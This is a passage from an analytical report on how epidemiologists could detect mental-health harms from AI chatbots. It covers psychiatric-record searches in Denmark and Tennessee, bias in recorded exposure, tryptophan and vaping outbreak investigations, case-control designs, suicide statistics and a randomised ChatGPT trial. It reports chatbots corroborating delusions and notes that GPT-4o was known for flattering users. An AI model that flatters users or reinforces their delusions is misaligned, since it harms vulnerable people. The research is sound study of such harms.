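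That problem could produce the entire result in the table even if the chatbot were harmless. If the chatbot had no effect, about 18 of the 90 emergencies would fall in weeks of heavy use and 72 in other weeks. But if 12 of those 72 people started using the chatbot heavily because they were already becoming ill, their emergencies would move to the first row. The counts would then be 30 and 60, with a rate ratio of 2, the same as in the table.

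Vaccine researchers can partly correct for cases where exposure depends on illness. *Risk of thrombocytopenia and thromboembolism after covid-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 positive testing* reports a dip in hospital admissions in the 28 days before vaccination, which suggested that people who had recently been ill were delaying vaccination. The researchers analysed those 28 days separately so that the dip would not make ordinary weeks look safer than they were. *Delayed Exposures and Pre‐Exposure Periods in Self‐Controlled Case Series Studies* examines how well this works when an illness delays vaccination for a short time.

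It would help less with chatbots. A man might become suspicious and sleepless in March, start talking to a chatbot all night in May and arrive in hospital in June. The hospital visit would be the only dated event in his record, so an analyst would find no sign that his illness began before he used the chatbot.

A related method, the case-crossover study, looks back from an emergency to see whether exposure was more common just before it than earlier. Bots and colleagues warn that this method overestimates the effect of exposure when exposure is rising in the whole population. Chatbot use has risen so fast that almost anyone is more likely to have used one last week than a year ago, whether or not they then had an emergency. Researchers can measure the rise in people who had no emergency and divide it out, but this works only if the trend was the same in both groups. It may not have been,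 because people who are getting worse may be taking up chatbots faster than everyone else.

These methods therefore suit sudden, non-fatal injuries with a known date, such as an overdose that the person survives, in people whose chatbot use varies for reasons unrelated to their health. Such cases are an important but small part of what people fear from chatbots.

### What Danish clinicians wrote down

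Researchers looking for chatbot harm in health records have had no dates of exposure, so they have had to search clinicians' notes for mentions of chatbots. The first large search, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard's *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (2025), covered the public psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants.

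Between September 2022 and June 12, 2025, 53,974 patients had at least one contact with these services, and staff wrote 10,712,856 notes about them. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and ten misspellings or variants of each, which they had asked ChatGPT to supply. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers independently read these notes, judged whether each was compatible with the chatbot having contributed to the patient's symptoms, and discussed their disagreements.

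They judged that 38 patients had notes compatible with harm. Their median age was 28, and 39% were women.

| Main problem | Patients |
|---|---|
| Delusions | 11 |
| Suicidal thoughts or self-harm | 6 |
| Eating disorders | 5 |
| Mania, obsessions or compulsions, depression, anxiety, ADHD symptoms, stress, other | Fewer than 5 each, 16 in all |

To protect patients' identities, the researchers could not describe individual cases or give exact numbers below five. They reported in general terms that some patients had delusions about a chatbot, or delusions that had hardened in conversation with one. Others used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive worries, to count calories or to look for methods of suicide. These problems are more varied than press coverage of "AI psychosis" suggests, and more than two thirds of the 38 patients had a main problem other than delusions.

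The search also found 32 patients who had used a chatbot in ways that seemed constructive for their mental health, such as learning about their illness, practising something like talking therapy or easing loneliness, and 20 who had used one for practical tasks. These counts don't show how common benefits are relative to harms, because a clinician is more likely to write down that a chatbot told a patient to eat less than that it helped with a job application.

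Olsen and colleagues say that the notes are not evidence that chatbots caused the harm, since nobody knows how these patients would have fared without chatbots. Staff had not asked patients about chatbots systematically, and the search used few terms and named only one product. Mentions of chatbots rose over the period. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff, and suspects that the study found only the "tip of the iceberg".

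The Danish records cannot show how often chatbots harm psychiatric patients, because they contain neither the number of patients who used chatbots nor the number whose condition worsened as a result. Dividing 38 by 53,974 gives about 1 in 1,400, but the 38 are only the patients whose chatbot use came up and whose clinician recorded it using a word on the list, and they may include some whom the chatbot did not harm. Most of the 53,974 have records that don't mention chatbot use, and many of them never used one.

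Surveys give some idea of how much chatbot use the notes miss. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of a German outpatient clinic, cites surveys in which roughly 25% to 50% of respondents used chatbots for their mental health. Use was surely lower in the first part of the Danish study. But if even a quarter of its 53,974 patients used a chatbot at some point, there were about 13,500 users, and the notes mentioned chatbot use for fewer than 1 in 100 of them.

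### Searches in other countries

*Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, October 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. It kept only patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder, so it could not have found cases like the Danish eating disorders. Of 73 patients whose notes mentioned AI in a relevant way, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that seemed to worsen their psychosis, 28 had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot harmlessly, for instance to find recipes.

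The 28 cases amount to 0.013% of all patients, or about 1 in 7,700. The Danish study found delusions in 11 of 53,974, or about 1 in 4,900. These figures are fairly close, but both searches depend on what clinicians happen to write, so they will miss many of the same people. Bergson and colleagues also say that their figure converges with OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania. But OpenAI's figure is five times as large, and it covers ChatGPT users over one week rather than hospital patients over more than three years, so there is no reason to expect the two to match, and a match would mean little.

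The study's comparison of patients with each other is more useful. Of the 28 patients whose psychosis a chatbot seemed to have worsened, 17 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of the 17 whose chatbot use was harmless and 8 of the 28 with delusions about AI alone. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 cases. It seemed to have set off new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Julia Sheffield, who worked on the study, suggests in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that people in a first episode are especially vulnerable because they badly want an explanation for what is happening to them. That is plausible, but the difference may also arise because psychiatrists take a much fuller history from a new patient than from someone they have treated for ten years, and so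 are more likely to hear about the chatbot.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases were recorded after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, compared with about 16 if cases had been spread evenly over the study. GPT-4o was known for flattering its users, so the excess is consistent with the model having caused it. Growth in chatbot use and in psychiatrists' awareness over the same two years would also produce an excess. The notes can't separate these explanations, and Bergson and colleagues make no causal claim.

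In Britain, South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust's *Use of artificial intelligence chatbots among South London and Maudsley service users* describes a project to search anonymised psychiatric records for mentions of chatbots, then review the records of people with psychosis to see whether chatbot use appears linked to their symptoms. This project, too, will depend on what staff wrote in the records.

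The proportion of patients reporting harm was much higher at a small clinic in Ibadan, Nigeria, where staff asked about AI. *AI-Related Stress and Suicidal Tendencies in a Primary Care Cohort* (Lindo, 2026) reports that staff screened 28 patients who had come in with anxiety, depression or stress in 2025. Twelve reported some kind of stress related to AI, and three said that a chatbot had worsened their suicidal thoughts. Three in 28 is about 150 times the Danish proportion for harm of every kind. With so few patients, the Nigerian figure could easily be several times too high or too low, and it relies on patients' own opinions about what made them worse. Even so, such a large gap is probably due more to clinicians asking about AI than to any difference between Nigerians and Danes.

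### What unrecorded use does to a comparison

If researchers went beyond searching for cases and compared patients whose records mention a chatbot with everyone else, they would count many chatbot users as non-users. Epidemiologists call this problem exposure misclassification.

In a hypothetical group of 100,000 patients, 40% use chatbots. Non-users have a 1% chance of a severe episode during the study, and chatbot use doubles it to 2%. Clinicians record chatbot use for one user in ten, whether or not the user becomes ill. The records then show 4,000 users, of whom 80 have an episode. The other 96,000 patients include 36,000 unrecorded users, who have 720 episodes, and 60,000 non-users, who have 600. Their combined 1,320 episodes give a rate of 1.375%. The observed relative risk is 2% ÷ 1.375% ≈ 1.45, although the true relative risk is 2.

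The comparison becomes less accurate as more patients use chatbots. If 80% of patients used them, and use still doubled the risk and was recorded at the same rate, the ratio would be only about 1.12, because most of the patients counted as unexposed would in fact be users. Researchers could then mistake a real and widespread harm for a negligible one.

A study that relies on poor records of chatbot use gives a minimum estimate of the effect only if clinicians record use equally often in patients who are ill and patients who are well. They probably don't, because psychiatrists have more reason to ask about chatbots when a patient has strange new beliefs.

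Suppose instead that chatbots do no harm, and 1% of patients have an episode whether or not they use a chatbot. Clinicians record chatbot use in 20% of the users who become ill and 10% of the users who don't.

| | Recorded users | All other patients | Observed ratio | True ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots double the risk; clinicians record 10% of users | 80 ill of 4,000 | 1,320 ill of 96,000 | 1.45 | 2 |
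| Chatbots do no harm; clinicians record 20% of ill users and 10% of well ones | 80 ill of 4,040 | 920 ill of 95,960 | 2.07 | 1 |

The harmless chatbot looks more dangerous than the harmful one. In both rows, the records show 80 ill people among about 4,000 known users, and a researcher with only the records could not tell from those figures how clinicians had been asking about chatbot use. Vaccine studies largely avoid this problem because a nurse records the dose before anyone knows who will fall ill.

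### Recording chatbot use

The simplest remedy is for clinicians to ask every patient about AI use, as Bergson and colleagues recommend. The case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* suggests asking which models patients use, how often, for what purpose, and with what effect on work and relationships. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients’ Use of AI* provides a structure for this conversation and a sample entry for the notes. The entry records daily hours of use, purpose, and whether the patient prefers the chatbot to people or has changed any important beliefs because of it. According to the framework, a note that says only "uses ChatGPT" has too little detail to be clinically useful.

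A paragraph like that would be good for the patient's care but hard to use in research, because software has to extract the hours and dates from prose that every clinician writes differently. AWARE deliberately doesn't prescribe a standard form. For surveillance, a form with a few fields would be better: product, hours of use in a typical week, main purpose and roughly when regular use began. Clinics already ask about smoking this way, whatever the reason for the visit.

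The timing of the question matters as much as its wording. If a psychiatric clinic asks at intake, most patients are already ill, so their answers can't show how they used chatbots when they were well. A family doctor who asks at a routine check-up records use before anyone knows who will become ill. Vaccine records are so useful for the same reason. The answers would go out of date quickly, though, so the question would need repeating at least once a year.

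Patients may not tell the truth about their chatbot use. Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, says in López González's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that patients sometimes worry about being judged. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some admit to using one but don't disclose what they discussed with it. Sarma's group is developing a questionnaire on problematic use, modelled on those for gambling, with questions about whether patients can still do tasks without a chatbot or feel that it understands them better than anyone else. These questions may detect dependence that a question about hours of use would miss.

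Even imperfect answers would help a great deal. In the example where chatbots double the risk, recording half of all users instead of a tenth would raise the observed ratio only from 1.45 to 1.6. But it would give researchers 20,000 known users instead of 4,000, so they could detect the excess with far more confidence. If clinicians asked everyone, they would also remove most of the upward bias that comes from asking only patients who worry them.

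Hospitals could also add codes. Diagnoses already have standard codes, and "external cause" codes record circumstances such as a fall from a ladder. The American set has one for using a hand-held electronic device at the time of an injury, but it doesn't record what was on the screen. Analysts can count codes across hundreds of hospitals without reading any notes, which is how Sentinel and the Korean study work.

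A diagnostic code for "AI psychosis" would be a mistake, at least for now, because clinicians would have to decide that a chatbot was the cause before entering it, and researchers would then be counting clinicians' opinions. A code for regular chatbot use, like the existing code for tobacco use, would not require that judgment. Staff would still have to enter it for well and ill patients alike. Busy staff tend to skip codes that don't affect payment, and they would probably remember this one mainly for patients with the most unusual stories.

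The most informative remedy is to link chat logs to medical records with the patient's consent. UCSF is already trying this in a study with Stanford University. According to UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Sarma's group is inviting patients at UCSF's psychiatry and behavioural health clinics to send in their logs, and will compare them with what it knows about each patient's mental health.

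Logs record details that the notes lack, most importantly the date and amount of use, so they would make a self-controlled study possible. If 10,000 psychiatric patients agreed to share their logs and 1% of them had an emergency in a year, the study would have about 100 events, slightly more than the 90 in the worked example. The method's assumptions would still be questionable, but the dated messages would help researchers judge whether the illness or the heavy use came first.

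As with any donated logs, the patients who take part will not be typical, since people who are paranoid or ashamed of what they wrote are likely to refuse. A study confined to psychiatric clinics also provides little evidence about the hundreds of millions of users who have never seen a psychiatrist. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by supplying the chatbot themselves, since they then know who had access. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment that gave some patients access to a chatbot, used administrative medical records and surveys of patients and physicians.

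Linkage can be valuable even if it doesn't cover everyone. Suppose a few thousand patients share their logs, which show that clinicians had noted chatbot use for 10% of users, whether ill or well. Researchers could then calculate that an observed ratio of 1.45 in the whole hospital reflects a true ratio of about 2. If clinicians had instead noted use for 20% of ill users and 10% of well ones, the same calculation would show that an observed ratio of 2.07 reflects no effect. A small linked study could therefore correct a much larger one that records chatbot use only with a checkbox, provided the patients who share their logs are not too different from those who don't.

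## Outbreak investigations and population statistics

Health agencies have sometimes found the cause of an outbreak without any record of who had been exposed to it, by asking both sick and healthy people what they had swallowed or inhaled. They did this in two American outbreaks, in 1989 and 2019, which turned out to be caused by products that people bought for themselves and doctors rarely recorded.

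### Tryptophan and a new muscle disease

L-tryptophan is an amino acid that American shops used to sell without a prescription. People took it for insomnia, depression and premenstrual syndrome. On October 30, 1989, New Mexico's health department learned of three L-tryptophan users with severe muscle pain and very high counts of eosinophils, a type of white blood cell (Eidson, Philen and colleagues, 1990, *L-tryptophan and eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome in New Mexico*).

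Three patients could all have taken tryptophan, a popular supplement, by coincidence, so investigators searched blood counts from nine laboratories for more cases. Their case definition required at least 2,000 eosinophils per cubic millimetre and incapacitating muscle pain, and it excluded anyone with one of about 20 diseases that could explain the blood count. It did not mention tryptophan. If it had required tryptophan use, every case would have been a user by definition, and asking patients whether they took it would not have helped show whether it was linked to the illness.

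CDC's *Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome and L-Tryptophan-Containing Products* (1989) reports that all 12 people who met the definition had taken tryptophan, compared with 2 of 24 neighbours of the same sex and similar age. (Eidson and colleagues count 11 cases and 22 neighbours, probably because they stopped at blood counts from October 31.) The investigators also asked about 32 other possible causes, such as vitamins, raw foods and water sources. With that many comparisons, one or two will usually look significant by chance, but none did here. A difference as large as the one for tryptophan would occur by chance only about 7 times in a million.

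Investigators in Minnesota repeated the study without knowing beforehand which patients used tryptophan. All 12 patients had taken it in the month before they fell ill, and none of the 12 people in the comparison group had taken it in a similar period.

The agencies acted before all of these results were in. CDC's *Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome Associated with Ingestion of L-Tryptophan* reports that on November 9 the CDC alerted every state health department and began to collect cases on a standard form. The FDA warned the public two days later. On November 17, the FDA announced that it would seek a nationwide recall, 18 days after New Mexico's health department learned of the first three patients.

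By July 1990 the states had reported 1,531 cases of what doctors now called eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome, including 27 deaths. According to *Eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome. Results of national surveillance* (1990), 97% of the patients had taken tryptophan before their symptoms began, and new cases had fallen sharply since the recall. The true total was higher, because the national system relied on reports from doctors and patients. *Contaminants in L-tryptophan associated with eosinophilia myalgia syndrome* (1993) puts the total at several thousand cases and 36 deaths.

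### Tracing the manufacturer

Tryptophan itself was an unlikely cause. Americans had been taking more and more of it since 1980, yet 91% of the patients had fallen ill in or after May 1989. Investigators therefore compared patients with healthy people who also took tryptophan, to see whether the two groups had used different products. The odds ratio divides the odds that a patient had used the suspect product by the corresponding odds for a healthy user.

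| Suspect product | Patients who used it | Healthy users who used it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon: one lot of 4,500 bottles | 14 of 29 | 2 of 32 | 14 |
| Minnesota: brands from one tablet maker | 20 of 30 | 8 of 36 | 7 |
| Minnesota, later study: tryptophan from one manufacturer | 29 of 30 | 21 of 35 | 19.3 |

The last row comes from *An investigation of the cause of the eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome* (Belongia, Hedberg and colleagues, 1990). The manufacturer was Showa Denko, one of six Japanese companies that made all the tryptophan sold in the United States. A larger Oregon study, of 58 patients and 93 healthy people, also implicated a single manufacturer, according to a summary by NEJM (1990).

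Showa Denko, which made tryptophan by bacterial fermentation, had introduced a new bacterial strain and used less powdered carbon in a purification step. Both changes were more common in the lots that patients had taken, with odds ratios of 6.0 for the strain and 9.0 for the carbon. But the two changes often occurred in the same lots, so Belongia and colleagues could not tell which one caused the illness. An AI company that changes its model and its chatbot's hidden instructions on the same day would have the same difficulty tracing a harm to one of them.

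Chemists found an unidentified substance in 9 of 12 lots of L-tryptophan used by patients with eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome and 3 of 11 lots used by healthy people. CDC's *Analysis of L-Tryptophan for the Etiology of Eosinophilia-Myalgia Syndrome* identifies a contaminant in the implicated products as a compound built from two tryptophan molecules. The contaminant may have caused the disease or only accompanied something else that did.

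Some epidemiologists later questioned the whole finding. They argued that publicity had influenced doctors' diagnoses and patients' memories. They also argued that the early studies had not established that patients took tryptophan before their symptoms began, since someone whose muscles ached at night might well have started taking it to sleep. In reply, *Tryptophan produced by Showa Denko and epidemic eosinophilia-myalgia syndrome* (1996) points out that the risk rose with the dose, that cases dropped abruptly after the recall, and that only one of the six manufacturers was clearly associated with the illness.

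The link to one manufacturer is probably the best of these answers. Sleeplessness could lead people to take tryptophan, and news coverage could help them remember taking it, but neither would lead them to choose tryptophan from a particular Japanese factory. The tracing was incomplete, though, because many people no longer knew which brand or lot they had taken.

### Vitamin E acetate in vaping products

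In July 2019, doctors at a children's hospital in Wisconsin told the state health department about five previously healthy teenagers with severe lung injuries. All had vaped. Millions of Americans had vaped for years without such an outbreak, so investigators suspected something new in the products.

The CDC's case definition required vaping in the 90 days before symptoms, abnormal shadows on a chest image, no sign of infection and no other plausible diagnosis. This was useful for counting patients, but every patient counted had vaped, so the cases could not show whether vaping was to blame. A definition of chatbot harm that requires a transcript has the same limitation.

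Investigators began by interviewing patients. Of 86 in Illinois and Wisconsin, 87% said they had vaped THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis. Most had got prefilled cartridges from dealers, friends or other informal sources. Two thirds named Dank Vapes, a label that many illegal producers put on their packets. Patients had reason to hide their cannabis use, and laboratories later found THC in the lungs of some who had denied using it.

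Livia Navon and colleagues then compared 66 patients in Illinois with 4,631 people who vaped and answered an online survey. After the researchers adjusted for differences between the groups, the patients had about nine times the odds of getting THC products from informal sources and three times the odds of using THC products more than five times a day.

The clearest evidence came from tests of patients' lung fluid and of the products. Benjamin Blount and colleagues tested fluid from the lungs of 51 patients and found vitamin E acetate, an oily substance that illegal producers used to dilute THC, in 48 of them. They found none in fluid from 99 healthy people. In Minnesota, a laboratory tested illegal THC products that police had seized. None of the 10 from 2018 contained vitamin E acetate, but all 20 from 2019 did.

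By February 2020, 2,807 people had been hospitalized or had died, and the CDC had confirmed 68 deaths. New cases had been falling since September. The agency concluded that vitamin E acetate was strongly linked to the outbreak, but it did not rule out that other chemicals contributed.

### Why these causes could be found

Both illnesses were unusual enough that few cases would have occurred by coincidence. Doctors seldom see a healthy teenager whose lungs fail without an infection, or a patient with crippling muscle pain and a very high eosinophil count. A delusion about a chatbot is also unusual, at least in its content. Depression is common, so an investigator who collected 100 depressed chatbot users would not know how many would have been depressed without the chatbot.

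A short delay between exposure and illness also helps investigators, because people can still remember what they took. This mattered less in the 1989 tryptophan outbreak. Kazura (1991) reports that patients had taken tryptophan for anywhere from about a month to several years before their symptoms began, and that some had stopped weeks or months earlier. But the outbreak began suddenly, which gave investigators reason to look for a recent change in the product. If a chatbot update caused a similarly sudden rise in some rare injury, investigators could also look for a recent change. They would have much less evidence to guide them if the harm grew slowly over several versions.

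Investigators could also still examine the suspect products. Patients had bottles with lot numbers, police had stored old cartridges, and vitamin E acetate remained in patients' lungs. A chatbot's transcripts may survive, but nobody outside the company can rerun a withdrawn model to see how it behaves.

### A case-control study of chatbot use

New Mexico's investigation was a case-control study. Researchers start with people who have the illness (the cases), choose similar people who do not (the controls), and compare their past exposures. This design suits rare illnesses because researchers don't have to follow a million people until 100 fall ill.

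In a hypothetical example, hospitals in one region admit 100 people with a first episode of delusions, and researchers recruit 200 controls matched by age, sex and neighbourhood. The researchers ask the patients about heavy night-time chatbot use in the three months before their first symptoms, and the controls about the same calendar months.

| | Cases | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy night-time use | 60 | 60 |
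| Little or none | 40 | 140 |
| Total | 100 | 200 |

The odds ratio is (60 ÷ 40) ÷ (60 ÷ 140) = 3.5, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.1 to 5.8.

The controls supply the denominator that reports and incident databases lack, without any company having to release data. If they are typical of the region, 30% of its people use chatbots heavily at night. In a region of a million people, 60 of the 300,000 heavy users became ill, as did 40 of the 700,000 others. The risks are 20 and 5.7 per 100,000, and their ratio is again 3.5.

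This works only if the controls are typical. Volunteers who answer an advertisement for a study of AI may use chatbots more than their neighbours, which would make the odds ratio too low. People who go to bed early may be easier to recruit than people who stay up all night, which would make the odds ratio too high if they also use chatbots less.

Inaccurate memory is a bigger worry. A person who has just had a breakdown searches the preceding months for an explanation, especially after reading about other people's chatbot delusions. A healthy control has no reason to search. Epidemiologists call the resulting error recall bias, and it could produce the entire effect in the example. If 40% of both groups had really been heavy users, there would be 40 among the cases and 80 among the controls. If 20 cases exaggerated their use and 20 controls forgot theirs, the counts would become 60 and 60.

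*Recall bias in epidemiologic studies* distinguishes biased memory from inaccurate memory. As with gaps in health records, mistakes that are equally common among people with and without the harm usually make it look smaller than it is, while biased memory can make a harm appear where there is none. The review places much of the responsibility on researchers, who control the questionnaire and interviews. They could, for example, use controls who are in hospital with another serious illness, since they will also have searched their memories. Better still, both groups could download their chat histories, which show hours of use without relying on memory.

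### When nearly everyone is exposed

A case-control study is unlikely to detect the effect of an exposure that almost everyone shares. If 98 of 100 cases and 190 of 200 controls had ever used a chatbot, the odds ratio would be 2.6, but the confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to 12. The result depends almost entirely on the two cases and ten controls who had never used one, and people who avoid chatbots are probably unusual in other ways.

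Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing users with each other, as the tryptophan and vaping investigators did. They might ask whether the cases talked to the chatbot for longer, had its memory switched on, or used a particular version. The version may be the most useful of these, for the same reason that the factory was in 1989. Illness can affect how long people stay up talking, but they rarely know which version of a model answered them, so they can't choose it because they are ill or exaggerate their use of it afterwards. This doesn't apply to companion apps, which people knowingly choose.

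To identify the version, researchers would need the company's logs or version labels in the histories that users download. They would also have to limit how many features they compared, or repeat the study with new patients, because a search through dozens of settings will turn up a few false leads.

### Counting emergency visits

An outbreak investigation starts after someone notices a cluster of cases, and syndromic surveillance is meant to reveal clusters sooner. Hospitals send health agencies a few facts about each emergency visit, usually within a day. These include the patient's age, the first diagnosis and a short phrase for the complaint, such as "chest pain". Software counts the visits that match a set of words or codes and raises an alert when there are more than usual. Most American emergency departments take part in the CDC's national system.

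In 2019, once analysts knew what to look for, they searched this system for vaping injuries. The visits had begun to climb by June, before the Wisconsin doctors raised the alarm, and they peaked in September. The early visits were in the data, but nobody had written a search that combined vaping with breathing problems. After the alert, the system was valuable for following the outbreak week by week.

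An agency could look for harms from chatbots by searching the complaint recorded at each visit for "chatbot" or "ChatGPT". It would probably find few visits, because staff would likely record a suicidal patient's complaint as "suicidal thoughts". Any increase in matches might also occur because nurses had started asking about chatbots. The agency could instead count all visits for suicidal thoughts or psychosis, which doesn't depend on anyone mentioning AI. But this count would mix the chatbot cases with a much larger number of others.

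A region might have 2,000 emergency visits a week for suicidal thoughts. Chance makes a count vary by about its square root, so the weekly number would typically be up to 45 above or below average. If chatbots added 20 visits a week, the increase would be too small to notice in any single week. Over a year, they would add 1,040 visits to an expected 104,000, while chance variation in the yearly total is only about 320. The increase would then be statistically detectable, but only if the expected number were exactly right. School terms, a new clinic or a change in how hospitals code visits could easily change the yearly total by 1%, which is as much as the chatbots added.

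### National suicide figures

Unlike methods that start from cases, population statistics reflect net harm. If a chatbot prevents a suicide, the national total is lower even though nobody can identify the person.

In a time-series comparison, researchers use figures from before a product spread to predict what would have happened without it, then compare the prediction with what did happen. This has worked for suicide at least once. Ronald Clarke and Pat Mayhew found that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while they rose in most of Europe. During those years the gas industry removed the carbon monoxide from household gas, which had been involved in more than 40% of suicides in 1963, so the effect was large. Officials had recorded the method of each death, so researchers could see that suicides by gas had almost disappeared.

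Any effect of chatbots is likely to be far smaller, and no such record would help to isolate it. The United States has about 49,000 suicides a year. The standard deviation due to chance is about the square root of that, or 220, so even if the risk stayed the same, the count would differ from its long-run average by more than 430 in about one year in 20. When researchers compare one year with the next, both counts vary by chance, so a rise has to exceed about 610 to be statistically significant.

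The actual changes are larger than chance alone would produce:

| Year | Suicides in the United States | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48,344 | |
| 2019 | 47,511 | −833 |
| 2020 | 45,979 | −1,532 |
| 2021 | 48,183 | +2,204 |
| 2022 | 49,476 | +1,293 |
| 2023 | 49,316 | −160 |

The average change, up or down, was about 1,200. Chatbots could have caused almost none of the changes before 2023, because OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. An additional 500 deaths caused by chatbots in 2023 would have raised the total by 1%, too little to detect in this table. The small fall that year is therefore weak evidence that chatbots were safe.

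The country was also coming out of the pandemic at about the same time, and a new national crisis line, 988, had opened in July 2022. ChatGPT spread through every state at once, so no part of the country can serve as an unexposed comparison.

A concentrated harm can be easier to see in a narrower group. About 500 American children aged 10 to 14 die by suicide each year. A rise of a little over 60 from one year to the next would exceed what chance usually produces in that group, but would be too small to detect in the national total. Researchers could also check whether rates changed more in age groups that use chatbots heavily than in those that don't. They would still have to rule out other causes that affect teenagers but not pensioners, such as social media and school closures.

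Psychosis is harder to track because the United States has no national count of first episodes. Denmark has a national register of psychiatric diagnoses, so researchers there could check whether the rate of psychosis diagnoses changed as chatbots spread. The searches of hospital notes in Denmark and Tennessee covered large patient populations, but they counted mentions of chatbots and did not test whether psychosis had become more common.

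### What death investigators record

National figures would be much more informative if death records mentioned AI use. The standard American death certificate has a question about whether tobacco contributed to the death, but none about chatbots. The CDC's National Violent Death Reporting System combines death certificates with reports from police and from coroners or medical examiners. Its staff code circumstances such as depression, job loss or trouble with a partner. Chatbot use would ordinarily appear only in the written summary of a death, and only if an investigator had found out about it.

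Investigators may not find out in time that a person who died had been confiding in a chatbot. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in early 2025. Her mother, Laura Reiley, wrote in *The New York Times* that the family discovered five months after her death that Rottenberg had confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist". An official inquiry into a death like hers would normally be over by then.

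Coroners can examine online activity if they can get the data. In 2022 a London coroner, Andrew Walker, concluded that material on social media had contributed to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell, after her family spent years trying to get data from the companies. Britain has since given its communications regulator the power to demand such data from online services when a coroner is investigating a child's death, although the law was written mainly for social media and search engines.

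Asking about AI use routinely in suicide investigations would be more useful for surveillance than a few thorough inquests. Investigators already ask relatives about alcohol, debts and previous attempts. They could also ask which AI systems the person used, roughly how much, and whether anyone has the account history. Researchers could use the answers in a case-control study comparing people who died by suicide with living people of the same age and sex. They would have to question relatives of people in both groups, because relatives may not know about a person's chatbot use. A mother, for example, may learn about her son's only when she unlocks his phone after his death.

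### The claim of a public health emergency

The AI Psychological Research Coalition's *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) describes a conference of psychologists and campaigners at the University of North Carolina on October 19 and 20, 2026. "We are in a public health emergency," said Dalia Hashad of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation and partner in the event, as quoted in SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026). Hashad added that even the companies did not understand the psychological damage their products could do.

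Under American law, the health secretary can declare a public health emergency. The government declared one over opioids in 2017, after annual deaths from all drug overdoses rose from about 17,000 in 1999 to 64,000 in 2016. The increase was so large that there was no need to rule out chance variation, and the drugs were listed on death certificates.

Nothing comparable exists for chatbots. If chatbots were adding 5,000 suicides a year in the United States, the annual total should have risen to about 54,000, unless something else had prevented a similar number. It has stayed near 49,000, which is evidence against a net effect that large. The same figures are compatible with several hundred more deaths or several hundred fewer.

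Hashad's second statement also weakens the first, because if nobody understands the damage, we don't know that it is large enough to be an emergency. But a lack of evidence is a poor reason to wait when so many people are exposed. The CDC suspended RotaShield on evidence it admitted was weak, although that decision was easier because the agency knew which injury it was trying to prevent.

The conference also discussed harms that death statistics would not record. SmarterArticles lists the seven areas that participants agreed needed urgent research, including attachment, learning and overreliance on AI. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped to organise the meeting, had surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one state. More than half used chatbots, and two to four in every classroom preferred interacting with an AI to another child. The survey measured use and preference, not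 harm, though the results may be worrying. Some of the children who preferred AI may have found other children difficult before they tried a chatbot.

More than 30 specialists at a World Health Organization workshop in January 2026 recommended recognising the use of generative AI as a "public mental health concern" and tracking long-term outcomes such as emotional dependence. Emergency department records and death certificates will not supply that information, so researchers would have to survey the same people repeatedly, starting before they become heavy users.

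## Trials and staged changes as tests of cause

Records and surveys can show that heavy chatbot users are lonelier or more often ill than other people, but loneliness or illness may have led them to use chatbots more. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of companion app users, found that heavier users had smaller social networks. The researchers could not tell whether chatbots had replaced friends or whether people who already had few friends used chatbots more.

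Following people over time only partly helps to establish cause. The Star's *Lonely?* (2026) describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 people, which gave no sign that using a chatbot makes people less lonely. The researchers tracked events such as break-ups and house moves to keep them from distorting the result, but they could adjust only for things they had asked about.

In a randomised trial, researchers assign participants to groups by lottery. Because the lottery doesn't depend on how lonely someone is, lonely people end up in every group in roughly equal numbers, as do people who differ in ways nobody measured. Any later difference between the groups is due either to chance, which a statistician can quantify, or to what the researchers assigned. This reasoning applies only to comparisons between the assigned groups. If participants decide for themselves how long to chat, a comparison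 of heavy and light users is observational, even within a trial.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

In the best-known trial, the two kinds of comparison are easy to confuse. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one format (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) and one type of conversation (personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice). They then measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

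The assignments made very little difference. In the first version of the paper, the estimated effects on loneliness were 0.04 or less on a scale from 1 to 4. Even those estimates were doubtful, because the researchers had adjusted them for time spent chatting, which the assignment itself had changed. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day and people with text averaged 4.4. People who type to a chatbot for ten minutes a day may differ from those who listen to an expressive voice for the same time, so comparing them partly undoes the random assignment. The revised paper reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

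Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but everyone in it used a chatbot, so the season could have been the reason.

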